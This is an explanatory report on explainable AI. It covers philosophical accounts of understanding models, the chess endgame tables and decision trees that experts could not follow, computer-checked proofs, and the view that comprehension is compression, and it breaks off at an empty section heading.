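# Understandable versus accurate: explanation and understanding in explainable AI

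## What it means to understand a model or its solution

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make computer systems and their outputs understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which a program adjusts a set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit past examples. Nobody writes down the rule that turns an input into an answer. The earliest AI systems, by contrast, worked from rules that a patient reader could follow. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, have millions of parameters and often far more. Researchers call them black boxes because a person can look at every parameter and still not know why the network produced a given output. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveyed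 about 400 publications on the problem and dated the wide interest in it to 2017.

Such a model can give right answers almost every time. Researchers have proposed several answers, but agree on little, about what else a person needs to understand it and how anyone could tell that she does.

In an invented example, a bank trains a model on its old loans. The inputs are each borrower's income, age, credit history and family size, and the output is either "will repay" or "will default". The bank then tests the model on 1,000 old loans that were not in the training data. The output matches what the borrower did in 950 of them, so the model's predictive accuracy is 95%. Predictive accuracy means how often a model's outputs match the right answers on cases outside its training data, or how closely they match when the outputs are quantities.

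A loan officer who has only this figure knows roughly how many wrong outputs to expect, but not which applicants will get them, what the output would have been for the same applicant on a slightly higher salary, or whether the model will still be 95% accurate after a jump in interest rates. Someone who understands the model can answer at least some of these questions. A very simple rule can also reach the same accuracy. If 950 of those 1,000 borrowers repaid, a rule that outputs "will repay" for everybody scores 95%, though a bank that used it would approve every applicant. Anyone can understand that rule at once, but it contains nothing about why people default.

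The worry about interest rates is an example of dataset shift, which happens when patterns in past data stop holding in new data. For this reason, the philosopher Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a good record alone can't justify trust in a model, because the model may have found only patterns that used to work. So besides accuracy we need the notion of explanatory adequacy, the degree to which a model or an explanation captures what makes the answers right, so that it carries over to new questions. Two models can have the same predictive accuracy, say 95% on the same loans, but very different explanatory adequacy if one relies on borrowers' ability to pay and the other on a quirk in how one branch filled in its forms.

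### An output, a model, or the world

People who say they want to understand the loan model may want different things. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants to know why the model predicted that she would default. An auditor wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. An economist may have no interest in the model itself and want to know why people default. In *Axe the X in XAI*, a later book chapter, Páez distinguishes the causes of a prediction from the causes of the predicted event, which can be very different. Suppose that the large families in the old data happened to live in a town where the main factory closed. The model may then output "will default" for large families. "Because she has four children" would correctly explain that output, but it would be wrong as an explanation of why anybody defaulted.

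The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the philosopher John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle. When a driver looks at the fuel gauge to learn about the fuel, the fuel is the object and the gauge is the vehicle. She could also study the gauge itself, though that is less usual. The auditor studies the loan model itself, while the economist wants to use it to learn about the borrowers. The economist's task is harder than the driver's because the driver needs only a reading. A list of accurate "will default" outputs gives the economist no reasons for the defaults, so she has to understand the relation inside the model before she can learn anything from it about defaulting.

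These points apply beyond loan models. A solution, in the broad sense, is whatever a system returns for a problem: a trained model, a rule, a plan, a proof or a move in a game.

In the 2019 paper, Páez argues that nobody can properly answer the applicant's question without some grasp of the whole model. He compares the applicant to someone who has heard many times that greenhouse gases warm the earth. This person knows why the earth is warming but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption the size of Krakatoa's, because that takes some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Similarly, an applicant who learns that her income was too low can't tell whether a higher income would have been enough, or enough only with a longer credit history. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a popular kind of explanation, which gives a change in the inputs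 that would have altered the output. Páez complains in the later chapter that a person learns from it how to change the output but not why it changes. That seems right, though an applicant who only wants the loan may not care why.

### The field's vocabulary

Writers on XAI use "interpretable", "transparent", "comprehensible", "understandable" and "explainable", sometimes as synonyms and sometimes with different meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues tried to define each of the corresponding nouns.

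| Word | Definition, in paraphrase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, or intelligibility | A model has it if a human can understand how it works without an account of its internal structure or algorithm | What "understand" means, and which human |
| Comprehensibility | A learning algorithm's ability to express what it has learned in a form that humans understand | The same, and how to measure it; researchers usually fall back on the model's complexity |
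| Interpretability | The ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in terms a human can understand | Whether the model or a person does the explaining |
| Explainability | Goes with an explanation that stands between a human and a decision-maker, as an accurate stand-in that humans can comprehend | How accurate, and comprehensible to whom |
| Transparency | A model has it if it is understandable by itself | By whom, and after how much effort |

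Each definition depends on the word "understand", directly or through "comprehend", but "understand" has no entry of its own. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues notice this dependence and call understandability the most essential concept in XAI, but they use it in two senses. In the list, it concerns how a model works, which is the auditor's question. A paragraph later, it measures how well a person can understand one of the model's decisions, which is the applicant's question. They also first treat interpretability and transparency as one feature, then give them separate entries.

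The other gap is the audience. "A human" could be the statistician who built the loan model or an applicant who left school at sixteen, and the applicant may not be able to follow a page of rules that the statistician reads in a minute. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues address this in their final definition, which starts from a given audience and counts an AI as explainable if it supplies details or reasons that make its workings "clear or easy to understand". This definition is better, but it still leaves "understand" undefined, and it would admit a reassuring explanation that has little to do with what the model computes (whether an explanation must be true is a separate dispute). They grant that it is hard to measure objectively whether somebody has understood, and they point to easier measures, such as how far a simplification cuts the number of parameters. Counting parameters measures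 understanding only if smaller models are easier to understand, which has to be tested on people.

In this report, an explanation is an account, given to someone, of why an output or a fact is as it is. A post-hoc explanation is one given after training, for a model that is not understandable by itself. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. A model or solution is understandable when a given audience can come to understand it with reasonable effort. Philosophers have argued at length about what "understand" means.

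### Having the right explanation

On the most direct view, a person understands why something is so when she knows the correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa defends this view, and he thinks that good theories of explanation and knowledge would make a special theory of understanding unnecessary. Michael Strevens also holds that understanding requires explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a person grasps a causal process by grasping an argument whose steps mirror it.

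A great attraction of this answer is that it requires a correct explanation, so merely feeling that you understand is not enough. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern theory of scientific explanation, distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people as well as a good one, as happens with conspiracy theorists. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are often badly wrong.

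Bradford Skow thinks a person can know an explanation without understanding why something happened. She may know that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, but to understand why it turned red, she would also need to know how acid does this. Others find this far too strict, since most people understand why their eyes water over a chopped onion and know nothing about the mechanism. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) offers a compromise, a formal logic in which understanding comes in levels. Having an explanation at all counts as minimal understanding, ordinary understanding requires some grasp of why that explanation explains, and a scientist's understanding is at a higher level. (Wei also mentions a related idea, that understanding involves compression.) On this account, the person in Skow's example has a low level of understanding rather than none,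 so the example no longer refutes the view that having an explanation brings understanding. Somebody would still have to decide which level a particular user of a model, such as a loan officer, needs.

A tester can check for this kind of understanding by asking a person for the explanation, comparing it with the model, and then asking why it holds. An officer might answer that the model classified an applicant as a defaulter because his credit history was short. The tester confirms this and then asks why a short history led to that classification. Without this last question, an officer could pass by memorising the explanation.

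With neural networks, a prior question is whether anyone can have the right explanation at all. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. On their account, the output can be deduced from a list of every weight in the network, every value in the input, and the rule that the most probable class wins. Páez devotes half of *Axe the X in XAI* to rejecting this. He says that such a list describes only one artefact, so it cannot serve as the general laws that Hempel's theory requires. He also argues that nobody can relate the weights back to inputs such as income or credit history, because the effect of each input depends on all the others, and that nobody can verify which of many equivalent settings of the weights produced the output.

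That last objection looks weak. Anyone who has the file of a trained network can read its weights, and the fact that other weights would have worked as well doesn't change what these are. But Páez hardly needs the objection. A loan officer given a printout of a million weights has a complete and correct explanation of every output, and understands nothing. Khalifa could reply that she has the explanation without knowing it in the relevant sense, but that reply needs an account of what it takes to grasp an explanation, which is still missing.

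### Being able to do things with it

Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld explain grasping in terms of what a person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others. People who work on XAI have good reasons to like this approach. They need a notion of understanding that psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists can share, that fits users with different needs, and that experiments can measure. It should also connect with the reasons people want understanding, such as fairness or accountability.

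For AI systems the approach yields six abilities, here with the loan model as the example:

- recognising: the officer sees that "0.07" on her screen is an estimated chance of default and not a rank
- assessing: she notices when an output is unreasonable, say a predicted default for someone with a high income and a spotless history
- predicting: she can tell beforehand what the model will output for a new applicant
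- intervening: she finds the change in an application that would reverse the output, or a developer alters the model so that extra income never counts against anyone
- explaining: she can state which inputs and parts of the model produce an output, and how they interact
- designing: a developer can specify from scratch what the parts are and how they fit together

Training a neural network does not count as designing it, since the person who trains it never specifies how it works. The abilities tend to get more demanding down the list, though intervening and explaining are about equally demanding and the order is loose. For example, a developer who can explain every step of the model may know too little about lending to notice an absurd refusal. Not everyone needs every ability. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess one output. An auditor needs to predict whether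 the model will keep treating groups alike, and a developer who finds that it does not needs to be able to intervene.

The simulation test, in which a person must predict a model's output on a new input, has become the standard way to measure understanding. It is less strict than simulatability, which requires that a person could carry out the model's whole computation herself, because a participant can reach the right output by any route. If the loan model outputs "will repay" for 95 applicants in 100, a participant who always guesses "will repay" scores 95% without understanding the model, so the experimenter has to balance the cases or compare the participants with such a guesser. The experimenter also needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, because people can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs.

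Two experiments that Páez reports show why the choice of ability matters. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) asked participants to name the factor that decided a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Explanations of the form "had this been different, the advice would have changed" improved neither score compared with no explanation. Rule-based explanations helped participants name the deciding factor but not predict the advice. If the experimenters had asked only about the deciding factor, they would have concluded that the rules gave people an understanding of the system. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) gave people saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that weighed most in a network's output, and found that the maps gave very limited help in predicting the output for new images.

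Krishnan objects that such abilities are more plausibly a result of a system's interpretability than what that interpretability consists in. The same worry applies to understanding. One person might understand the loan model but lack the words to explain it, and another might repeat an explanation she doesn't understand. Defenders of the approach can answer the second case reasonably well, because she would fail if asked to rephrase the explanation or to predict a range of cases that differ from the one she learned. They mostly concede the first case, since they claim only to offer a notion of understanding good enough to test, not an account of its essence. Understanding is a person's state of grasping how something works or why it holds, and it is best kept distinct from the evidence for it, which is what the person can then do.

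### Knowing that and knowing how

The six abilities put saying and doing on a single scale. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) separates "comprehension", knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", knowing how to do something. Each can range from shallow to deep.

Their main example is a seven-line program that prints the counting song about 99 bottles on a wall. It uses a while-loop, which repeats a section of code as long as a condition holds, here that the count is above zero. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines inside the loop repeat. With deep comprehension, she sees that the loop lowers the number its condition depends on, that the program will eventually print "1 bottles", and that the same kind of loop could retry a download over a bad connection. Shallow enabledness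 lets her change the program to start the song at 77, and deep enabledness lets her rearrange the code to correct the grammar.

The argument for two scales is that a person can be high on one and low on the other. Native speakers of English use "she is running" and "she runs" correctly but usually can't say what governs the choice. Someone else may know a great deal about spinning wheels, fibres and twist and be unable to spin a usable thread. Neither case fits well on a single scale from little understanding to much. Buschmeier and colleagues also point out that depth is often unnecessary, since a person who only wants to get one thing done may find a long explanation annoying.

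The matching test pairs a task with a question about it. A loan officer who handles altered applications correctly but can't say why probably has deep enabledness and shallow comprehension, although Buschmeier and colleagues add that this pattern can also mark a learner in transition. They cite studies by Susan Goldin-Meadow in which learners failed a mathematics problem and could not explain their attempt, but their hand gestures carried information relevant to the right answer. People's claims about their own understanding are weaker evidence. Someone can nod along without understanding, but a follow-up question that makes sense only to someone who has understood is good evidence.

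Comprehension and enabledness may not be separate scales. Buschmeier and colleagues concede that comprehension can be observed only through abilities, which are forms of enabledness, and that very shallow comprehension rarely occurs with very deep enabledness. Even the question half of the test measures an ability, that of answering "why?" If we follow this reasoning far enough, the scheme turns back into a list of abilities with the verbal ones on one side. It still helps to know which side an experiment has measured, because a learner can improve on one and not the other.

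### Success in use

Páez would give up "explanation" as the goal and speak of "understandable AI" instead. One of his reasons is that explanations, as philosophers of science use the term, must be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque network. Another, from the 2019 paper, is that a physics student can hope to master the best explanations in physics one day, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist. People also come to understand things by means other than explanations. A mechanical model of the planets can make their apparent backward motion clear to someone who could never put it into words. A subway map is easier to use because it gets distances and tunnels wrong, as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. The counterpart in AI is the surrogate model, such as a small decision tree that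 roughly reproduces the outputs of a large network.

In the later chapter, Páez measures understanding by success in using what one knows, rather than by truth or explanation. A person who understands a system can say what would happen if things were different, and can fix the system, improve it, profit from it or even game it. The standard depends on the setting. He borrows from de Regt the point that in the seventeenth century only a mechanics of bodies pushing on one another counted as intelligible, while after Newton action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. A test of understanding therefore has to start from the user's job. For the loan officer, the test might be to review a stack of files, some with bad outputs, and be scored on how many of those outputs she overrules.

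Understanding a model depends on its form as well as its content. Páez cites a study by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) in which people solved credit-scoring problems more accurately, faster and with more confidence using decision tables than using decision trees or written rules. He adds that the participants were 51 graduate business students and the models were extremely simple, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else.

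A person can still use a model successfully without understanding it. Páez himself quotes Wachter and her co-authors as wanting explanations to help a person act "rather than merely understand", which presupposes that the two are different. Or suppose a broker notices that a loan model favours applicants who write their middle name in full, and earns well by coaching his clients to do so. He is gaming the system, which Páez lists as a sign of understanding, but he has no idea why the trick works. In his 2019 paper, Páez is scornful of this sort of knowledge, which matches inputs to outputs without showing how the model connects them, and he compares it to trust in an oracle.

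The two papers are compatible only if success must extend beyond the pattern a person already knows. The broker will be helpless when the bank retrains its model, and he will not anticipate the problem. To distinguish him from someone who understands the model, a tester should ask about situations outside his experience, for instance by describing a change to the model and asking which of his clients it would hurt.

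## Correct solutions that experts could not follow

One reason to understand a loan model is that a person who understands it has some chance of catching its mistakes. This reason doesn't apply when a solution is certainly correct. Computers have produced such solutions for some chess endgames and mathematical theorems, and experts who studied them still found something missing.

### Thompson's endgame table

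At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. The program looked up its moves in a table of every legal position with those four pieces, about 1.9 million according to the chess software company ChessBase, and had no strategy.

A computer builds such a table backwards, from the end of the game. If White has the queen, the steps are roughly these:

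1. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate, or in which White has safely captured the rook (a king and queen beat a lone king).
2. Among the positions with White to move, mark each one that has at least one move to a marked position.
3. Among the positions with Black to move, mark each one in which Black can move but every legal move leads to a marked position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round marks nothing new, and note for each position how many moves away the end is.

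White can force a win from every marked position and from no other. The side with the queen then picks the quickest win, and the side with the rook picks the slowest loss. This play is perfect because the computer has followed every reply to every move to the end of the game, whereas other chess programs looked some moves ahead and estimated who stood better.

Thompson invited international masters to take the queen and beat the program. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reprints an account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning. The masters could not win, even after many attempts. The program kept finding defences that looked bizarre to them, such as moving the rook away from its own king. They wanted to ask about its strategy, but neither the program nor Thompson could explain it, and the answer was always "It's in the table."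 In ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, a witness recalls that other strong players at a tournament in New Jersey called the ending "quite easy" and then repeatedly failed to win it.

People could learn something about this ending, but they had to work it out for themselves. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, under the rule that gives a player fifty moves to make progress. *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX's annotated record of the games, says that Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves. *Mark Rubery Chess*, a newspaper column, reports that he prepared for a rematch and captured the rook on move 50. Players now also have names for parts of the ending, such as the "third-rank defence", which Rubery takes from the grandmaster John Nunn.

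Experts had more trouble with harder chess endings. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that after A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied two bishops against a knight, a test showed that he had mastered only part of the ending. For two bishops against a queen, an ending with some hundred million positions, they asked 13 grandmasters to divide one of the longest winning lines into phases. Three replied, and all three asked them to keep the comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the complexity had awed the rest, though the grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying, such as being busy.

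Michie thought that science might even gain from accurate but opaque programs, because their surprising predictions would push scientists to find new explanations. But he worried about opaque machines that run factories, air traffic or air defence. Two supervisors might have to step in if such a system broke down. If it did something as odd as a chess program separating its king and rook, they would ask whether it was malfunctioning and get the same useless answer each time. Michie concluded that a system's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable", so that people can inspect them and also show when they are wrong.

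The comparison with chess is imperfect. If the supervisors knew that their system was as reliable as Thompson's table, they should leave it alone, however oddly it behaved. They need to understand it because they don't know that it is this reliable, and nobody can list every situation that an air-traffic system may face. The masters in Toronto, by contrast, had no reason to doubt the program's moves, but they could not see what made the moves good, so they could not learn to play that way.

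Srinivasan and colleagues turn Michie's demand into a sign of understanding. In their view, a person who refutes a machine's explanation must have understood it. In one of their examples, a radiologist judged a system's explanations for 30 chest X-rays. The system had checked the X-rays for Covid-19, with a claimed accuracy of over 99%. He called 13 of the explanations incomplete or incorrect, including four for diagnoses that he accepted. The absence of a refutation doesn't show a lack of understanding, since a person can also understand an explanation and agree with it. Their criterion would also credit someone with understanding an explanation that she rejects because she has misread it. An entry in Thompson's table contains a move and no reasons, so a master has no explanation to refute.

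### Decision trees for chess

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, hoped that machine learning could compress such giant tables into compact rules that would both explain and predict. These rules usually took the form of a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, wrote a program called ID3 that learns decision trees from examples. It builds a tree that fits a small sample of cases and tests it on others. It then adds the cases that the tree got wrong to the sample and builds a new tree from scratch, repeating this up to about 20 times on a hard problem. Quinlan tried ID3 on the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight, to decide whether the side with the rook, moving first, could force checkmate or the capture of the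 knight by its second move. Chess masters can need half a minute to answer this for one position, and they occasionally get it wrong.

Quinlan described each position by 49 features and gave 715 examples to ID3. In 34 seconds it produced a tree with 177 nodes (its questions and verdicts together). The best program he could write by hand took him months, was no more accurate, and ran five times slower. But according to Michie, a chess master who looked at the tree could not understand even scattered parts of it. Michie's laboratory saw the same thing with other chess material, and companies saw it with programs for finding faults in circuit boards.

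*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) attributes the experts' difficulty to the high complexity of the trees. That is plausible for a tree with 177 nodes, but smaller trees were hard to read too. Michie gives an example in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*. Any chess player can easily tell whether a position with two kings and a white rook is illegal. It is illegal if the rook attacks the black king, if the kings stand next to each other, or if two pieces share a square. The learning program received only six numbers, the coordinates of the three pieces. Its first trees scored 67%, no better than always guessing "legal". Michie and Michael Bain then added the differences between each pair of numbers, and the new trees scored about 98%. But these trees were bulky, with 40 to 50 nodes each, and so opaque that even a reader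 who knows these rules can't find them in the tree.

Inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, had earlier produced short, clear theories for the same task. They were incomplete, though one scored as high as 91%.

Alen Shapiro's work gives the best evidence about what the trees lacked. He took the 209,718 legal positions in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. A program that learned directly from 36 features produced a tree of 83 nodes, which Michie calls "an end-game theory for Martians". Shapiro then built another version from the same 36 features with the help of a chess master. He showed the master positions and asked what he needed to know about each to judge it. The master named eight intermediate concepts, and the program learned a small tree for each. At the top level,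 White wins if White can safely capture the rook, or if none of four obstacles is present:

- Black has a simple way to delay the pawn
- a black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen
- White's king is in stalemate
- Black threatens a delayed skewer, an attack on one piece through another

Endgame specialists who questioned this system felt that it had a better grasp of the ending than they did.

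Both versions answer the same question from the same features, so the Martian tree was hard to follow because of how it expressed the answer, not because of the chess. Its 83 nodes fit on a page, but it lacked the concepts the master added, which chess players already use or can readily pick up. The method takes a lot of a specialist's time, which Michie thought was the main reason academic researchers neglected it. His only evidence that it worked is the specialists' impression.

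Researchers are still working on readable chess strategies. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) frames the task as inductive logic programming. The learner gets a vocabulary for describing positions and examples of moves that a target player would and would not make. It must find rules that, together with the vocabulary, imply all of the moves the player would make and none of the others. Neither condition requires the rules to be understandable, so that must come from the vocabulary and from limits on the kind of rule allowed. Shapiro's result suggests that the vocabulary matters a lot. The subject remains a small part of chess research. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026 and found explanation among the less explored topics.

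### Michie's three grades of machine learning

In the 1980s Michie judged machine learning by two measures, predictive accuracy and how well people could comprehend what the program had learned. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-strong machine learning*, note that later definitions tended to keep only accuracy, because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. But Michie had proposed a way to test comprehensibility in 1988, when he distinguished three grades of machine learning. In the summary given in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), they are as follows:

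- weak: the program's predictions improve as it learns from data
- strong: the program also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols
- ultra-strong: the program also communicates what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone

Quinlan's tree shows why Michie needed the third grade. The tree counts as strong because it consists of explicit questions about chess positions, but it was useless to the master. The third grade requires an experiment to test whether readers understand a tree, instead of relying on the programmer, who may find it perfectly clear.

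A case from the 1970s, described in Michie's 1985 article, may come close to ultra-strong learning. Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, helped to write rules for diagnosing 19 of them. On 376 new cases, his rules were right 83% of the time, while rules that a program had learned from 307 examples misdiagnosed only one plant. Jacobsen improved his own rules until they reached 93%, then gave them up and adopted the machine's as his reference. So an expert could read the machine's rules and wanted to use them. But Michie gives no figures for Jacobsen's own diagnoses before and after he adopted them, and ultra-strong learning requires that comparison.

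A higher score is also not quite the same as understanding, as the broker's trick with middle names showed. On an easy task, people may learn so much from the data alone that even an excellent explanation doesn't raise their scores. Experimenters have since used the third grade to test people, and some machine-learned rules made them worse at the task.

### Proofs by computer

Many mathematicians expect a proof to show why a theorem is true, not only that it is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered a smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could be shrunk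 to a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the choice of a smallest map, so no map needs five colours. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat it by hand.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek went much further in this direction. They asked whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The first result is easy to check, because one suitable colouring is enough. For the second, 800 processors ran for about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which another program checked.

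A small part of this proof can be explained in words. The number 7,825 is the largest member of seven triples, for example 625² + 7,800² = 7,825². Every successful colouring of the smaller numbers must make the other two numbers red in at least one of these triples and blue in at least one other, so either colour for 7,825 completes a triple of a single colour. The proof's only explanation of why every colouring must do this is the 200 terabytes of data, which can't be used to work out what would happen with three colours.

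In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. In his view, people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared this to a beginner who prints the first 10,000 prime numbers and then finds that the list is not what she wanted. For Thurston, mathematicians make progress by improving human understanding of mathematics, and theorems are only part of that.

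Thurston's evidence included his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. Other mathematicians soon left the field and advised their students to stay out of it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He came to think that he had given his colleagues answers when they wanted ways of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people the background. One person's memories can't show how often this happens, but they show that correct results can make a field less attractive to the people who would have to explain them.

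Thurston's complaint arose again, on a larger scale, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of heavy computation each. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs explicitly enough that a computer can check every step.

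The other manuscripts are open to doubt. OpenAI withdrew three the next day, after a sign error was found, and revised 14 more. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even a Lean check guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result is new or worth having.

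Mathematicians' reactions depended partly on whether they were judging the results or the papers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the model's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal, the discipline's best-known prize. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of its author found that one of his favourite problems had been solved. He tried to read the paper, but it was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is a second-hand story about one paper, but it resembles the chess master's experience with Quinlan's tree.

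Before this release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that AI companies' rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

### Understanding a correct solution later

Defenders of computer proofs can reply that a proof doesn't have to be clear at first. Once a theorem is proved, people can look for a simpler argument, and a proof checker will catch any mistakes. Michie similarly remarked that opaque predictions may spur scientists to find explanations. OpenAI seems to take this reply seriously, since it plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results, and somebody edited its manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable.

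History gives this reply some support. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list of arrangements in the four-colour proof to 633, still far too many for a person to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a fully machine-checked version, which removed the remaining doubts about correctness but did little to show why four colours are enough. People did get a readable account of Shapiro's ending, but only after a chess master had supplied the concepts. Shortening a proof may not be enough to make it understandable. Somebody also has to want to do the work, and Thurston's colleagues left the field even though they had his theorems.

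A correct solution is useful even to people who can't follow it. Chess players can use Thompson's table to settle any argument about who is winning with a queen against a rook, and a mathematician can build on a checked theorem without reading its proof. Both also give people something reliable to test their own explanations against. But they are of little help with new questions. The table for queen against rook has perfect predictive accuracy, but it contains nothing that helps with two bishops against a knight, so Thompson had to compute another table for that ending.

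## Conciseness as a measure of whether a solution makes sense

Thompson's table is far too long for anyone to memorise, while Shapiro's account of the pawn ending is short enough for a chess player to remember. Many philosophers and computer scientists have thought that this difference in length is what matters. Applied to solutions, their view is that a solution makes sense to the degree that someone can state it briefly and still get the answers from the statement. A statement makes more sense than another if it is shorter and yields the same answers, or if it is the same length and yields more of the right answers.

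Conciseness would be a convenient measure of whether a solution makes sense, if it worked, because a computer can count symbols quickly while testing people's understanding is slow. Conciseness is the shortness of a description in a stated language, for a stated reader. People who use the measure often don't state the language or the reader, and this omission causes most of the problems with it.

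### From unification to compression

In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of phenomena that people have to accept as independent. Gases are the usual example. Scientists once had separate laws for how a gas responds to pressure and for how fast it spreads through a room. Both laws follow from the assumption that a gas consists of molecules that obey Newton's laws, so people can accept that one assumption instead of each law separately. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in terms of arguments, holding that science gives understanding when it draws many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) compares such views to "global" explanations in XAI, which cover a whole model and not just one output.

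Counting laws is awkward because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman needed an extra condition to rule this out. Counting symbols avoids the problem, since the joined law is as long as the two separate ones. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin measured theories by their length and summarized the idea as "comprehension is compression". On his view, a theory is like a computer program that prints the observations, and it is worth having only if it is shorter than the observations.

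Some AI researchers hold a similar view. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of language models, who thinks that a program that compresses text well enough must pick up the facts behind the text. To predict how a detective story ends, for instance, the program has to work out who committed the crime. Philosophers of understanding, by contrast, had said very little about compression until Daniel Wilkenfeld made it central to his account.

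### Wilkenfeld's conditions

In *Understanding as Compression* (2018), Wilkenfeld begins by comparing himself with his logic students. Just after cramming for an exam, they may be able to recite more logic than he can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 lines that he has never memorised. He doesn't need to memorise it, because he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and some rules of thumb. He claims that being in this position is what it means to understand logic, not just a result of understanding it.

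His definition compares two people. One understands a thing better than the other, in a given context, to the extent that she meets these conditions:

- she has a mental representation of the thing, and a mental process for unpacking it
- by unpacking it she can generate more information of the kind that is useful in that context, and she has some idea of which information is relevant
- the representation is accurate
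- the representation is shorter

Wilkenfeld would drop the demand for accuracy if convinced that people can understand through falsehoods, but he considers the other conditions essential. A fellow graduate student of his once memorised an entire proof for an exam. If the student had forgotten one line in the middle, he would have been lost, whereas a trained logician could have worked it out.

Because the definition is comparative, it can also handle very simple cases. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long. She seems to be a counterexample because she has nothing to unpack. But his wife, who has sat through meetings herself, can say what makes them run long and what mood he is probably in. She understands his lateness better than the child does, and the definition requires no more than that. It also doesn't count a good memory against anyone.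 Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he could also rebuild it by repeated addition.

Wilkenfeld acknowledges that his account resembles Friedman's and Kitcher's. He disagrees with them because they base understanding on arguments. A person can understand, without deriving it from anything, that the carpet has a stain because she knocked over the ink.

### Counting features, rules and words

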